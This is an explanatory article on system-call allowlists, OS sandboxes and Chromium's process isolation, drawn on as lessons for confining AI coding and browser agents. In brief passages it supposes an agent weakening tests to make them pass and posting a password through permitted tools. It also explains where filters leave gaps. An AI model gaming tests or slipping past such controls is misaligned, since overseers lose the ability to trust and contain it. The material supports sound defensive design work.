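# Lessons from system-call allowlists and browser sandboxes for restricting AI agents

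## What are a system-call allowlist and an agent action policy?

A system-call allowlist is a list of the requests that a program may make to the operating system, which refuses all others. Developers of operating systems and browsers have used such lists for about thirty years to run untrusted code, such as a downloaded program or the scripts in a web page. An agent action policy applies the same idea to an AI agent, a language model that works through a task by running commands, calling tools or using a browser. The policy is the set of rules for which of these actions are allowed. Agent policies are a few years old, so the older lists provide a much longer record of how such rules hold up against attackers, software updates and impatient users.

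### Process, kernel and system call

A small backup program opens a document on the disk and sends a copy to another computer over the network. It needs the kernel, the central program of the operating system, for both steps because the kernel controls the hardware. *xv6* (Cox, Kaashoek and Morris, 2025), a textbook built around a small teaching system at MIT, defines a process as a running program with its own memory for instructions and data, and the kernel as the special program that provides services to all the processes.

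The processor runs processes in user mode, where trying to access the disk directly raises an error, and runs the kernel in kernel mode, which has no such limits. As Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau point out in *Mechanism* (2019), without this separation any process could read or write the entire disk, and file permission checks would protect nothing.

A system call is a request from a process to the kernel. The process puts the number of the service, with details such as a file's name, in an agreed place. It then executes an instruction that switches the processor into kernel mode, at an entry point that the kernel fixed when the machine started. The kernel checks the number and the details, does the work or refuses it, and returns control to the process. On Linux the backup program makes roughly these calls:

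1. `openat` opens the document. The kernel checks that the user has the right to read it and returns a small number that stands for the open file.
2. `read` copies the contents into the program's memory.
3. `socket` and `connect` set up a connection to the other computer.
4. `sendto` passes the contents to the kernel for transmission.
5. `close` and `exit_group` tidy up and end the program.

Ordinary file permissions offer limited protection here because the program runs with the rights of the person who started it. It could open that person's other files and send those too. In their 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder call the remedy confinement, which means that a borrowed program may have access to data but cannot release it.

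The kernel also contains bugs, and a hostile program may be able to reach one through a system call. The trusted code that confined code can reach, and whose bugs it could therefore exploit, is called the attack surface. Kerrisk (2023), in *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface*, counts about 400 system calls on Linux, treats each as a possible route of attack, and notes that most programs use only a small part of them. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, likewise notes that many calls stay open to processes that never use them. If the kernel refuses those calls, the process loses nothing and an attacker who takes it over has fewer ways to attack the kernel.

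### Allowlist, denylist and default deny

NIST, the US standards institute, defines an *allowlist* in its glossary as a documented list of specific elements that a policy allows. It uses matching wording to define a list of blocked elements, which is usually called a *denylist* in computing. Older texts use "whitelist" and "blacklist".

The definitions don't specify how to treat an unlisted action. Under default deny, the system refuses any action without express permission. An allowlist in the strict sense includes that rule, while a denylist permits whatever it does not mention. The choice between them matters because the set of system calls grows. If the set of actions were fixed and complete, the choice would hardly matter, since anyone could convert one list into the other.

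Suppose that in 2019 an administrator wants the backup program to open its one document and then no other file. Once the document is open, a filter she has installed starts checking each system call against a list. (On Linux, the filter is usually a kernel feature called seccomp.) She could write a denylist that forbids `open`, `openat` and `creat`, the calls she knows can open a file, or an allowlist that permits only `read`, `socket`, `connect`, `sendto` and the few others the program still needs.

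Linux 5.6 then adds a new call, `openat2`, which does everything `openat` does and more, according to the Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*. Sarai submitted its manual page, in *document openat2(2)*, in early 2020, when the call had just entered the Linux source. The administrator's denylist has no entry for `openat2`, so the filter allows it, and an attacker who controls the backup program can open the user's other files again even though nobody has changed the rules. Her allowlist has no entry for it either, but with an allowlist the filter refuses any unlisted call, so the files stay protected.

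The allowlist fails in the other direction, by blocking calls the program needs. Suppose it covers the program from the start and therefore includes `openat`. The developer later switches to `openat2`, perhaps to make the program safer by using options that refuse file names leading outside a chosen directory. The filter blocks `openat2` because it isn't on the list, and the backups stop.

Linux adds system calls often enough to make this a routine problem. The Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* lists more than twenty added from Linux 5.1 to 5.14.

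Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)* recommends using an allowlist wherever possible, because it is "more robust and simple" and because a denylist must be updated whenever the kernel gains a dangerous call. *seccomp unsafe at any speed* (2022) calls that advice unrealistic. It argues that programs mostly reach the kernel through a library whose maintainers may change the calls behind any function at any time, so a program's author cannot know which calls to list. The manual's argument is mainly about what an attacker gains from an outdated list, while the second argument is about the labour of keeping a list current. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because an allowlist can give an attacker little when it is outdated and still be hard to maintain.

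A filter also cannot confine a program by itself. It can check a call's number and the raw values passed with it, but it cannot follow a reference into the program's memory to read a file's name. A list that permits `openat` therefore permits it for every file the user may open. According to the Linux kernel documentation, system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox" but a tool for people who build them. A sandbox is a set of restrictions meant to limit the harm that untrusted code can do. For the backup program, it might combine the filter with restrictions that allow access to only one folder and one network address.

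An escape occurs when confined code does something the sandbox's builders meant to prevent. The cause can be a kernel bug or a careless entry on the allowlist. If the builders meant to keep the user's passwords on the machine, a program that sends them elsewhere has escaped, even if the allowlist permits every call it uses.

### AI agents and tool calls

The second example is a coding agent. A developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where `auth.ts` is a file of code and the tests are short programs that check it. Anthropic's *agent loop*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes what might happen next. The model first sends a request to run the command `npm test`, and the output shows three failures. It then requests to read `auth.ts` and the test file. Next, it requests an edit to `auth.ts` and a second test run, in which all three tests pass. It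 finishes with a short report.

Each of these requests is a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The model only produces text. A program around it, the harness, reads the tool call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which uses it to produce its next output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as the use of AI models that act on computer systems for a human user by calling tools in a loop.

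According to Anthropic's *how claude code works*, the agent can access the project's files and run any command that the user could run. Much of what it runs is code that no human has reviewed. *Sandlock* (2026), a design for confining such code on Linux, lists four kinds: shell commands that the model proposes, scripts from package registries, build steps and third-party plugins.

The single tool call `npm test` starts processes that open files, start other processes and may contact the network, all through system calls. *ClawLess* (2026), another design for confining agents, enforces its rules at the system-call interface because the model's commands reach files and networks through the kernel, however unpredictable the model is.

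### Three places to restrict an agent

The operating system is the lowest of the three. Its rules apply to every process the agent starts, whatever the model's reasons for starting it. For the failing test, the operating system might let those processes write only inside the project's folder. The difficulty is translating a person's rule, such as "may read this file", into system calls. Several calls bear on reading a file, including near-duplicates such as `open` and `openat`, and *ClawLess* needs a table to convert the rule into the right calls.

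An egress allowlist applies where traffic leaves the machine or sandbox, and it names the destinations that confined code may contact. The coding agent might need only the registry that supplies its packages. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that one agent system, IronClaw, limits its tools' network requests to a list of permitted web addresses.

The harness can check a tool call before running it. In Anthropic's software, for example, the rule `Bash(npm *)` approves commands that begin with `npm`. Rules can also be specific to a task. An agent told to make a test pass could weaken the test, so Anthropic's *give claude a feedback loop* recommends a check that blocks edits to test files while the agent is fixing code. When the harness refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message. Anthropic notes that the model then typically tries a different approach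 or reports that it could not proceed.

An action policy may use all three places, and there are good reasons not to rely on just one. A rule that covers only the editing tool doesn't stop a shell command from changing the same test file, but a read-only folder enforced by the operating system stops both. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* argues more generally that a sandbox works only if all the relevant effects pass through it. *Beyond Training* (2026) classifies the policy and the sandbox separately for a related reason, which is that the sandbox still limits what a tool can do after the policy has authorised the call.

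Even together, the allowlist and the action policy leave a gap. *LACUNA* (2026), which proposes checking an agent's code before any of it runs, argues that a fixed list of resources cannot control the flow of information inside a permitted operation. If the coding agent may read the project and post to the site that hosts it, no entry on either list stops it from posting a password it found in the project. The backup program had the same problem with `read` and `sendto`.

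### What the two kinds of rule have in common

A system-call allowlist and an agent action policy both require actions to pass a checkpoint, which compares them with a list and applies a default to any the list omits. Someone has to keep the list up to date.

| | System-call allowlist | Agent action policy |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The kernel's entry point for system calls | The operating system, the network exit and the harness |
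| List | Numbers of system calls, sometimes with conditions on their inputs | Commands, tools, files and network destinations |
| Default | Refuse | Refuse, ask the user, or pass the action to another check |
| Upkeep | Developers of the program or of the sandbox | The agent's maker, the user or the user's employer |

Each product's default needs checking, because the name of a setting can mislead. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, the option `allowed_tools` lists the tools an agent can use without asking for approval. Tools that aren't on the list remain available, and another setting determines what happens when a call needs approval. The option is therefore default deny only if that other setting blocks calls to tools that aren't on the list.

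The two kinds of policy differ more in upkeep. The developer of an ordinary program can write its policy once, or someone can derive the policy from the code. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that neither option is available for an agent, because its only specification is the user's request and it composes new programs as it goes. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in a project's tracker. The narrowest sufficient policy lets the agent open that page and write in the comment box. When the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, the right permissions change.

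### Durability and maintenance cost

Two quantities show how well such a list serves its owner, and neither has an established name in computer security. Durability, as used here, is how long a restriction keeps its intended effect. An attack can end it, and so can loosening, which means widening the list or switching a restriction off to keep software working. Maintenance burden is the work of keeping the list correct as software and tasks change, plus the breakage whenever it is wrong. The arrival of `openat2` shows the difference. When the administrator installed the new kernel, her denylist stopped doing its job, though nothing visibly broke. Her allowlist kept working but broke the backups, which somebody had to repair.

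One sign of durability is the time to first escape, which runs from a sandbox's release to the first known case of code getting out. It depends heavily on how many skilled people have tried, so an obscure sandbox can look stronger than it is. Another sign is patch delay, the time between the discovery of a flaw and the fix reaching users' machines. During that time, anyone who knows of the flaw may be able to bypass the restriction. Neither measure includes unreported escapes, so both tend to overstate the sandbox's durability.

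The number of changes to the list is the plainest evidence of maintenance effort, since each change took somebody's time. The direction of the changes also matters. A long run of additions may mean that the maintainers are keeping pace with new software, or that they are giving in to complaints. A list that never changes may fit its program perfectly, or nobody may be maintaining it. Breakage reports show how the list affects users, though they come late and are incomplete. The Linux man-pages warn that a filter can cause failures in rarely used parts of a program, where tests are unlikely to find them.

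The share of users who switch a restriction off is evidence about both its burden on users and its durability. Those users found it too burdensome to keep, and it stopped protecting their machines even though no attacker defeated it.

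## How were system-call allowlists built?

In 1996, Goldberg, Wagner and two colleagues at Berkeley built Janus, one of the first tools to confine ordinary programs by checking their system calls. At the time, web browsers passed many downloaded files to helper applications, such as the document viewer ghostscript, which ran with all the user's rights. A malicious document that exploited a bug in the viewer could therefore read or change anything the user could. In *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (1996), the researchers rejected repairing the helpers one at a time, since ghostscript alone had more than 60,000 lines of code. They also decided against changing the operating system, because few people would install a modified kernel and a mistake in it could create new security holes.

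### A monitor beside the program

Janus instead used a debugging feature of Solaris, a version of Unix, that let one process watch another and stop it at chosen system calls. When the viewer tried to open a file, Solaris paused the viewer and woke Janus. Janus read the call's arguments, compared them with its rules, and either let the call continue or made it fail.

Janus read its rules from a configuration file. The line `path allow read,write /tmp/*`, for example, loaded a module that checked file names and set it to allow reading and writing in the folder for temporary files. Each module could approve a call, reject it or do neither, and Janus refused any call that no module approved. The sample policy always allowed `read`, `close` and `fork` (which creates a new process), always refused `mount` and `setuid`, and checked the arguments of calls such as `open`, `rename` and `kill`.

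Janus also let every `write` through, because a process can write only to a file or connection it already holds, and Janus had checked the `open` call that produced it. Not checking the most common calls kept Janus fast. Goldberg and colleagues timed two viewers on 16 files, with 50 runs per file under Janus and 50 without it, and found no significant slowdown.

Janus took about 2,100 lines of code, and the five viewers that Goldberg and colleagues tried all worked under a strict policy. Solaris could report a blocked call only as "interrupted", and some programs respond to that error by retrying forever, so Janus killed any program that made the same forbidden call 100 times in a row. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledged that their method suited only programs that need few privileges, and that each new operating system would require its own analysis of which calls were safe.

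### Recurring mistakes

In 2003, after several rewrites of Janus, Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* described five kinds of mistake that he and his colleagues had made or nearly made. Most arose because the monitor and the kernel were separate programs that could interpret the same call differently.

Janus kept its own record of which network protocol each connection used. The record could be wrong because Janus's programmers had overlooked one of the ways a Unix process can renumber its connections. They knew Unix well and other people had read the code, but nobody noticed the error until a rewrite several years later. Garfinkel advised querying the kernel and never keeping a copy of its state.

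Other mistakes came from the size of the Unix interface. A program forbidden to open files can still create one by crashing, because the system may save the contents of its memory to disk. The program may also reach a file through a system service that runs outside the sandbox. Garfinkel recounts three successive attempts to write a safe rule for symbolic links, file names that redirect to other files. Each attempt looked sound but failed on a combination of calls its designers had not considered.

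A sandbox can do harm even when it correctly refuses a system call. Some programs start with administrator rights and then make a system call to give them up. If the sandbox blocks that call and the program doesn't check whether it succeeded, the program keeps running with administrator rights. Garfinkel found this flaw in several common background programs on FreeBSD, another Unix system.

Race conditions, in which the outcome depends on the order of concurrent events, shaped later designs more than any other mistake. A monitor checks a call slightly before the kernel carries it out. If the call refers to a file name in memory that another part of the confined program can change, the kernel may open a file that the monitor never approved. Garfinkel's version of Janus dealt with this by copying such arguments into the kernel's own memory before checking them, which took up a quarter of its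 kernel code. It still didn't support programs with several threads (streams of execution that share memory).

### Systrace and the recorded policy

Users still needed a way to write the allowlist. Systrace, a tool for OpenBSD, Linux and other Unix systems, addressed that problem. In *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies*, Provos (2003) called policy generation "an often neglected problem" and offered two ways to generate policies.

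In automatic mode, the user ran the program normally while Systrace recorded its system calls. For each new call, Systrace added a line to the policy that permitted the call with those arguments. Some lines then needed editing. If a program created a temporary file with a random name, the recorded line matched only that name and the policy would block the next run, so a person or a script had to replace the random part with a wildcard.

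In interactive mode, Systrace opened a window whenever the program tried a call the policy did not cover. The user could permit the call, refuse it, end the program or add a broader rule. Once the policy seemed complete, the user could turn off these prompts, and Systrace would then refuse and log any call not in the policy. Provos acknowledged that recording works only if the program and its data are harmless at the time, and that it misses any part of the program that doesn't run. He therefore paired it with the interactive mode, but that mode relies on a user who can tell a rare, legitimate action from an attack.

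Systrace policies could be quite specific. One let a name server, which translates domain names into numerical addresses, listen only on its standard port and enter only two named folders. Monkey.org, a provider of Unix accounts, used Systrace to confine more than 200 users and generated policies for about 250 programs. On average, each policy permitted 71 system calls, out of the several hundred that Unix systems usually offer.

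Systrace's speed depended on where it checked each call. It handled the simplest cases inside the kernel, which raised the time for a trivial call from 0.35 to 0.46 microseconds. When the check needed the policy program, which ran outside the kernel, the same call took almost 38 microseconds. Compiling a piece of software, which involves many file operations, took 31% longer under Systrace.

Provos also reported solving the race problem. Systrace replaced a call's arguments with checked copies that the confined program could not alter. Twelve years later, OpenBSD's developers still listed among Systrace's faults races in calls whose arguments point to further pointers.

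### From four calls to a filter in the kernel

Linux took almost the opposite approach in 2005. Its new feature, seccomp, didn't require anyone to write a policy. A process that switched it on could make only four system calls: `read`, `write`, `exit` and `sigreturn`, which a process needs to resume after an interruption. The kernel killed the process if it made any other call. The process could do calculations on data that arrived through a connection it already had, but it couldn't open a file or ask for more memory. The list needed almost no maintenance, but very few programs could run within its limits.

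In 2012, Linux 3.5 made the list programmable by letting a process give the kernel a small filter program. These filters were written in the language of the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which administrators already used to select network traffic. According to isopenbsdsecu.re, a website that reviews OpenBSD's defences, the system's leader, Theo de Raadt, thought it "insane" to have to write a program to observe one's program. But the design removed the separate monitor, which eliminated much of what Garfinkel had warned about.

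A decision under seccomp-BPF runs as follows:

1. The process installs the filter. Unless it has administrative rights, it must first give up the ability to gain privileges by starting another program. Otherwise a hostile user could start a privileged program under a filter that sabotaged it, for example by blocking its attempts to drop those privileges.
2. The process makes a system call. The kernel puts the call's number and its raw arguments into a small record, along with a code for the processor architecture.
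3. The kernel runs the filter on that record. The filter should check the architecture first, because on some machines one number can stand for different calls, depending on how the program makes them.
4. The filter returns an answer. If the process has installed several filters, the kernel runs them all and obeys the strictest answer.
5. The kernel carries out the call or refuses it.

For the backup program, once its document is open, a filter might look like this in pseudocode:

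```
if architecture is not x86-64:
    kill the process
if call is socket:
    if the first argument is "internet, version 4": allow
    otherwise: return the error "not permitted"
if call is read, connect, sendto, close or exit_group:
    allow
for any other call:
    return the error "not permitted"
```

A real list would be longer, since even a small program makes calls to manage its memory.

Returning an error for a blocked call lets the program recover, and the filter's developer can choose an error code that avoids the endless retries that troubled Janus. But the program may ignore the error and continue in a dangerous state. Killing the program prevents this but means a crash. The Linux kernel documentation describes several other responses. One allows the call and logs it, which helps a developer find out which calls belong on the list. Another passes the decision to a supervising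 process, much as Systrace did, and has the same race condition if the supervisor checks data that the program can still change.

### What the filter cannot tell apart

Many system-call arguments are plain numbers, such as an amount of data or a connection type. Others are pointers, which refer to a place in the program's memory that holds a file name or a network address. The filter is not allowed to follow these pointers.

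The restriction removes the race on arguments. As Garfinkel had pointed out, the kernel copies plain numbers out of the processor's registers as soon as the call begins, so another thread can't change them after the check, though it can change text in memory until the kernel reads it. Because a seccomp filter can check only the copied numbers, the kernel acts on exactly the values that the filter approved.

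The drawback is that the filter cannot check much of what a program does. In the example above, it can require an internet connection but cannot check the destination, because `connect` passes the address through a pointer. A stolen document can therefore go to any computer that will accept it. The filter can recognise a `read` from open file number 5, but it cannot identify which file that number refers to. It also keeps no record of earlier calls, so it cannot enforce a rule such as "no sending after reading the password file".

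New system calls can put more information where filters can't read it. `openat` passes its options as a number, so a filter can allow opening files for reading and refuse opening them for writing. `openat2` passes its options in a block of memory that the filter can't read, so the filter must allow or refuse the call regardless of those options.

This is the technical reason the kernel developers warn that filtering "isn't a sandbox". To enforce rules about program logic or information flow, they recommend adding other mechanisms, such as a Linux security module, a part of the kernel that can check access to the actual file.

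A process can't remove its filter, every process it starts inherits the filter, and any filter added later can only tighten the rules. Otherwise, an attacker who took over the program could switch the filter off. But because the filter is permanent, the list must include every call the program will need until it exits, including those it needs only once, during startup. Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues (2026) report in *SysComb* that most programs in real use install one permissive filter at the start and rarely change it afterwards.

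### pledge groups calls by purpose

OpenBSD's developers concluded that the single system call was the wrong unit for restricting programs. On a 2015 slide, they wrote that Systrace was "not easy to use intelligently" and that they had failed to make its use mandatory. The only success they counted in more than ten years was the sandbox around the part of OpenSSH, a remote-login program, that handles connections before users log in.

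Recording also had a flaw that more thorough recording could not fix, because a program's normal behavior could itself be dangerous. The OpenBSD developer tedu (2015) discussed `patch`, a tool that applies changes to files. It used to run the text editor `ed` for some changes, which was dangerous when the input was hostile. He thought a Systrace policy would probably have saved nobody, because policies customarily allowed whatever a program normally did, and `patch` normally ran `ed`.

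OpenBSD's replacement was `pledge`. A program passes the kernel a short string of keywords, each of which permits a group of calls with a common purpose. According to the manual page, OpenBSD's *pledge*, the developers chose the groups by studying the way many existing programs worked. `stdio` covers ordinary input and output on files and connections that are already open. `rpath` allows opening files for reading, `inet` allows internet connections, and `dns` allows only looking up internet names.

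The backup program could pledge `stdio rpath inet` when it starts. Once it has opened the document and connected to the other computer, it could pledge `stdio` alone. After that, it could not open another file or make another connection. As with seccomp, it cannot regain permissions it has given up. By default, the kernel kills a process that breaks its pledge.

In *evolution of seccomp*, kees (2015) describes `pledge` as the same idea as seccomp with less granularity, and notes de Raadt's remark that a Linux library could imitate it by sorting system calls into categories. He also objects to OpenBSD's description of the alternatives as optional, since `pledge` too protects only programs that choose to call it. Both points are fair, but a seccomp filter could not copy all of `pledge` by itself, because some of OpenBSD's groups depend on the name of the file. For example, a pledged program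 may read the system's time-zone data even if it may open no other files.

The more important difference is that OpenBSD's developers maintain the list along with the kernel, the standard library and the basic programs. If the library starts using a new system call, they can add it to the right group without changing the pledge in any program that relies on that group. On 25 April 2016, OpenBSD removed Systrace from its build with the comment that "pledge is the glorious future that awaits". This arrangement works less well for other people's software. The reviewer at isopenbsdsecu.re notes that developers must carefully divide long-running programs into separate processes before `pledge` can restrict them tightly.

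The groups need upkeep too. In March 2026, OpenBSD dropped the keyword `tmppath`, which had given programs access to temporary files, after an outside report prompted a review (OpenBSD 2026). The developers spent about two weeks removing it from the base system and also had to fix 18 add-on packages. Any program that still uses the keyword now gets an error. Version 7.9, released that May, also closed a loophole. The kernel had made exceptions for a few files that the standard library needs, but any other code in a pledged program could use those exceptions too. A new system call reserves them for the library. Groups make mistakes rarer and let developers fix them in one place, but each mistake affects every program that uses the group.

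### Capsicum limits a program to what it holds

Capsicum, which researchers at Cambridge and Google developed for FreeBSD around 2010, doesn't need a separate system-call allowlist for each program. A process first opens the files and connections it needs, then enters "capability mode". The kernel then refuses any call that looks something up by a global name, such as a file path, a network address or another process's ID. The process can use only what it already holds, and each file or connection can have its own limits, such as permission to read but not to write.

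The backup program would open its document, connect to the other computer and enter capability mode. It would be left with one readable file and one connection, and could still send anything in the file over that connection. Capsicum doesn't have to inspect file names or addresses then, because the program can no longer use them, so the pointer problem mostly disappears. Janus had used a similar idea when it checked `open` but not `write`. FreeBSD's developers still have to decide whether capability mode should allow each new system call, but they do so once for all programs.

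Capsicum requires more work from programmers. Many programs open files throughout their run, often deep inside a library. Under Capsicum, they must either open everything in advance or get later files from a broker, a trusted process outside the sandbox. When de Raadt proposed `pledge` in July 2015, under its first name, `tame`, he rejected Capsicum because it requires deep rewriting of programs, according to *Tame et OpenBSD* (patrick_g, 2015). The Japanese technology site gihyo.jp judged the two practically equal in function, which holds for a program that has pledged only `stdio`. But a program that has pledged `rpath` can still open files by name, which Capsicum's capability mode forbids.

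### Three ways to derive a list

Most Linux software has not been rewritten for Capsicum or divided up for `pledge`, so someone must still work out which system calls to permit. A developer can write the list by hand, record the calls the program makes while it runs, or use a tool that analyses its code.

Programmers who write an allowlist by hand can use their knowledge of what the program is for, which neither of the other methods uses. But they can miss system calls made inside libraries. They find out about these when something breaks, and then tend to allow more calls than the program needs. The developers of QEMU, which emulates whole computers, eventually replaced their allowlist with a denylist.

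Recording produces a short list, but it can contain only the calls made during the recording. If a program makes a call only in an error handler that runs once a year, the list will probably omit that call, and the filter will block it when the handler runs. Rossi and colleagues used the test suites of nine popular server programs, and these tests exercised 79.3% of the code on average. Some of the remaining code may make calls that no test triggered.

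Static analysis, by contrast, tends to permit too many system calls. Sysfilter, a tool from 2020, analyzes a finished program without running it. It works out which functions can call which others and permits every system call that could be reached through them. The allowlist therefore covers code that rarely runs, but also code that never runs. A program may use only a handful of the hundreds of functions in a shared library, and sysfilter often cannot prove that the rest are unreachable. Rossi and colleagues note that sysfilter permits too many calls for this reason.

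Confine, also from 2020, combines the two methods for containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. It first runs the container to see which programs start, then analyses each of them for the calls it could make, including calls in code that rarely runs. If a program starts only in unusual circumstances, Confine may never analyse it, and the filter may lack the calls it needs.

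An allowlist built by recording a program's system calls tends to break the program, and somebody then has to repair it. One built by analysing the program causes less trouble but leaves more system calls available to an attacker. Confine and sysfilter each produce one filter for the program's whole life, so the filter has to allow the calls made at start-up too.

### SysComb: a separate list for each phase

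SysComb (2026) tries to remove that last source of excess. The developer identifies a few points where the program enters a new phase, such as when a server finishes starting. SysComb attaches probes to these points from inside the kernel, so neither the program nor the kernel needs changing. During a recording run, it logs the system calls made in each phase and the order of the phases. Later, it enforces a separate allowlist for each phase and blocks any transition between phases that did not occur in the recording.

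It can apply the lists in two ways. One follows seccomp's rule that a list may only shrink, so the start-up phase must also include everything that later phases need. The other gives each phase only its own calls, which means that some permissions can come back. Rossi and colleagues accept this because the kernel controls the changes and the program cannot choose them freely. They divided the life of each of the nine servers into four phases and compared the number of permitted calls with a single recorded list:

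| Phase | Reduction if lists only shrink | Reduction if each phase has its own list |
|---|---|---|
| Starting up | none | 35% |
| Waiting for connections | 12% | 48% |
| Serving a request | 21% | 22% |
| Shutting down | 76% | 76% |

The request-serving phase matters most for security because that is when the program receives data from strangers. In this phase, both methods remove only about a fifth of the permitted calls, and the second removes barely more than the first.

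The effect on attacks was somewhat larger. Rossi and colleagues took 45 known kernel flaws and counted how many of the nine servers' filters would have blocked the calls that lead to each. For 17 of the flaws, the list for the serving phase protected more servers than the single list did. Attackers reach one of the flaws through `openat2`, which even the single lists blocked on all nine servers. They reach another through `write`, which no filter blocked because servers need it to respond to clients.

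SysComb adds little delay. A minimal system call took 166 nanoseconds with no filter and 217 with seccomp. With SysComb, it took 303 if the tool only logged forbidden calls and 487 if it blocked them. The evidence that its filters don't break programs is weaker. All nine servers passed their test suites under the new filters, but the same test suites had been used to produce those filters. The result confirms that SysComb records calls accurately, but it doesn't show how often a filter would block calls from the fifth of the code that the tests did not reach.

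## How do browsers confine web pages?

Systrace, sysfilter and SysComb all take a finished program and look for the shortest allowlist it can run under. Browser developers instead changed the program. They moved the code that handles web pages into processes that need very little from the operating system, and gave the rest of the work to a broker process. Google has built Chrome this way since its release in 2008, and publishes most of the code as Chromium.

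### Renderers and the browser process

Barth, Jackson and Reis explained the design that year in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*. Internet Explorer 7, Firefox 3 and Safari 3.1 each ran as a single unit, usually with all the user's rights. An attacker who exploited a bug in the image decoder could therefore read the user's files and, in most cases, install software.

Chromium has two main kinds of process. A renderer process interprets a page's code, decodes its images and runs its scripts. The browser process, which Barth and colleagues call the browser kernel, manages the windows, keeps cookies and saved passwords, and handles disk and network access. It is also the renderers' broker. In the original design, each tab had roughly one renderer.

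The developers divided the work largely according to where bugs had turned up in the past. For example, the browser process fetches the small icon on a site's tab but sends it to a renderer for decoding, because image decoders have a long record of security flaws. The renderer returns a plain grid of pixels, which the browser process copies to the screen.

The browser also had to work with existing web sites, and several earlier research browsers with stricter designs did not. Barth and colleagues therefore made the browser process limit only what the renderer as a whole may request, without tracking what happens inside a page. They wanted to stop a hostile page from installing software, recording keystrokes in other programs or reading the user's files, but did not try to protect one web site from another once an attacker controlled a renderer.

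To estimate the benefit, they examined 129 flaws patched in the three rival browsers in the year to July 2008. Of the 54 that let an attacker run code, 38 were in parts that Chromium keeps in the renderer. Another 11 were in parts it keeps in the browser process, and eight of those came from poorly checked inputs to system calls. More sandboxing would not have helped with those eight, because the browser eventually has to make the call. The estimate shows how often an attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape Chromium's sandbox, but not how hard that flaw would be to find, since all 129 came from browsers without this design.

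### From a link to a saved file

Suppose a user clicks a link to download a report. In the design that Barth and colleagues describe, the download proceeds as follows:

1. The renderer works out the address behind the link and sends the browser process a message asking for the download. It cannot save the file itself.
2. The browser process checks whether this renderer may request this type of address. Any renderer may request a web address, but most may not request a `file` address, which refers to the user's own disk.
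3. The browser process fetches the report from the network. (Chromium has since moved the network code into a separate process.)
4. The browser process directs the report to the download folder and checks its name against a denylist. The list includes `Desktop.ini`, for example, which Windows treats as instructions for displaying a folder.
5. The browser process writes the file to the disk with the user's rights.

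An attacker who controls the renderer can send the same message and could use it to put unwanted files in the download folder, but these rules would stop him from adding a program that runs when the computer starts. The folder rule doesn't depend on knowing what is dangerous. The name check is weaker because the developers had to think of every dangerous name in advance.

Uploads need a different rule, since a renderer that could name any file for upload could steal any file. The browser process displays the file chooser itself and records which file the user picked for which renderer. Picking the file grants permission to upload it, without a second dialog. This permission is probably broader than the user intends, because the renderer can send the file to any site, not just the one on the screen, for as long as the renderer runs.

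### The sandbox on Linux, Windows and macOS

On Linux, Chromium combines two layers of sandboxing. The first uses namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process its own view of part of the system. According to Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox*, a renderer starts with new namespaces for processes and networks, and with an empty, read-only folder as the root of its file system. It therefore cannot reach other programs, the network or the user's files. The second layer is a seccomp filter, which refuses system calls that the renderer does not need.

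Each layer makes up for a weakness in the other. The filter cannot limit `openat` to particular files, but the renderer's file system contains nothing to open. Namespaces don't stop a process from trying system calls that might expose a kernel bug, but the filter blocks many of those calls. When the renderer needs access that these layers block, it sends a message to the browser process.

Chromium's developers still have to maintain the filter, because its list must cover every call the renderer might make, including calls from code they did not write. They rely on extensive tests inside the sandbox to find these calls. They no longer use two other Linux mechanisms, SELinux and AppArmor, but would like to add Landlock, which lets a program restrict its own access to files.

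On Windows, Chromium relies mainly on permission checks to confine a renderer. When a process tries to open a file or similar object, Windows compares the object's permissions with the process's token, a record of its identity and rights. Chromium's *Sandbox* explains that a renderer's token fails almost every check, so the browser process opens what the renderer needs and passes it over. Further restrictions stop the renderer from starting other programs, using the clipboard or sending messages to other programs' windows. The token does not protect files on a USB stick in the FAT32 format, which has no file permissions to check. Windows offers no practical way to block system calls one by one, but since Windows 8 Chromium has been able to switch off the large group handled by the system component `win32k.sys`.

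On macOS, Chromium uses Seatbelt, a sandbox built into the operating system. Chromium supplies a profile that denies every operation except those it lists, such as reading files in a particular folder or contacting a particular system service. The kernel checks the profile against the actual file or service, so it can enforce distinctions that a seccomp filter cannot. As on the other systems, the renderer sends the browser process requests for operations that its profile denies.

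### Site Isolation

The original design left web sites exposed to each other. Shortly before Chrome's first public test version, its developers found that a flaw in the handling of XML, a common data format, let a page request content from addresses it should not have been able to read. The browser process blocked requests for the user's files but fulfilled requests for other web sites, because ordinary pages constantly load images and scripts from other sites.

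One renderer could also hold pages from several sites. An attacker's page could embed a page from the victim's bank in a frame, and both pages would share a process. Only checks inside that process kept them apart, and an attacker who had taken over the renderer could bypass those checks. The attacker could also ask the browser process for any site's cookies.

*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google closed most of this gap. The work was first aimed at renderer bugs, but in 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that exploit how processors run instructions ahead of time. With them, a script could read other data in its own process even if the browser had no bugs. Browser makers tried making clocks less precise and changing how scripts run. Reis and colleagues judged both approaches incomplete and instead kept data worth stealing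 out of the attacker's process.

Under Site Isolation, each renderer may hold documents from only one site, meaning one registered domain, so `mail.example.com` and `shop.example.com` can still share a process. If a page embeds a frame from another site, a different renderer draws that frame, and a separate process combines the frames into the displayed page. The browser process tracks which site each renderer belongs to and refuses a renderer's requests for another site's cookies or passwords. It can also shut down a renderer that makes such a request, because a renderer that is working correctly never makes one.

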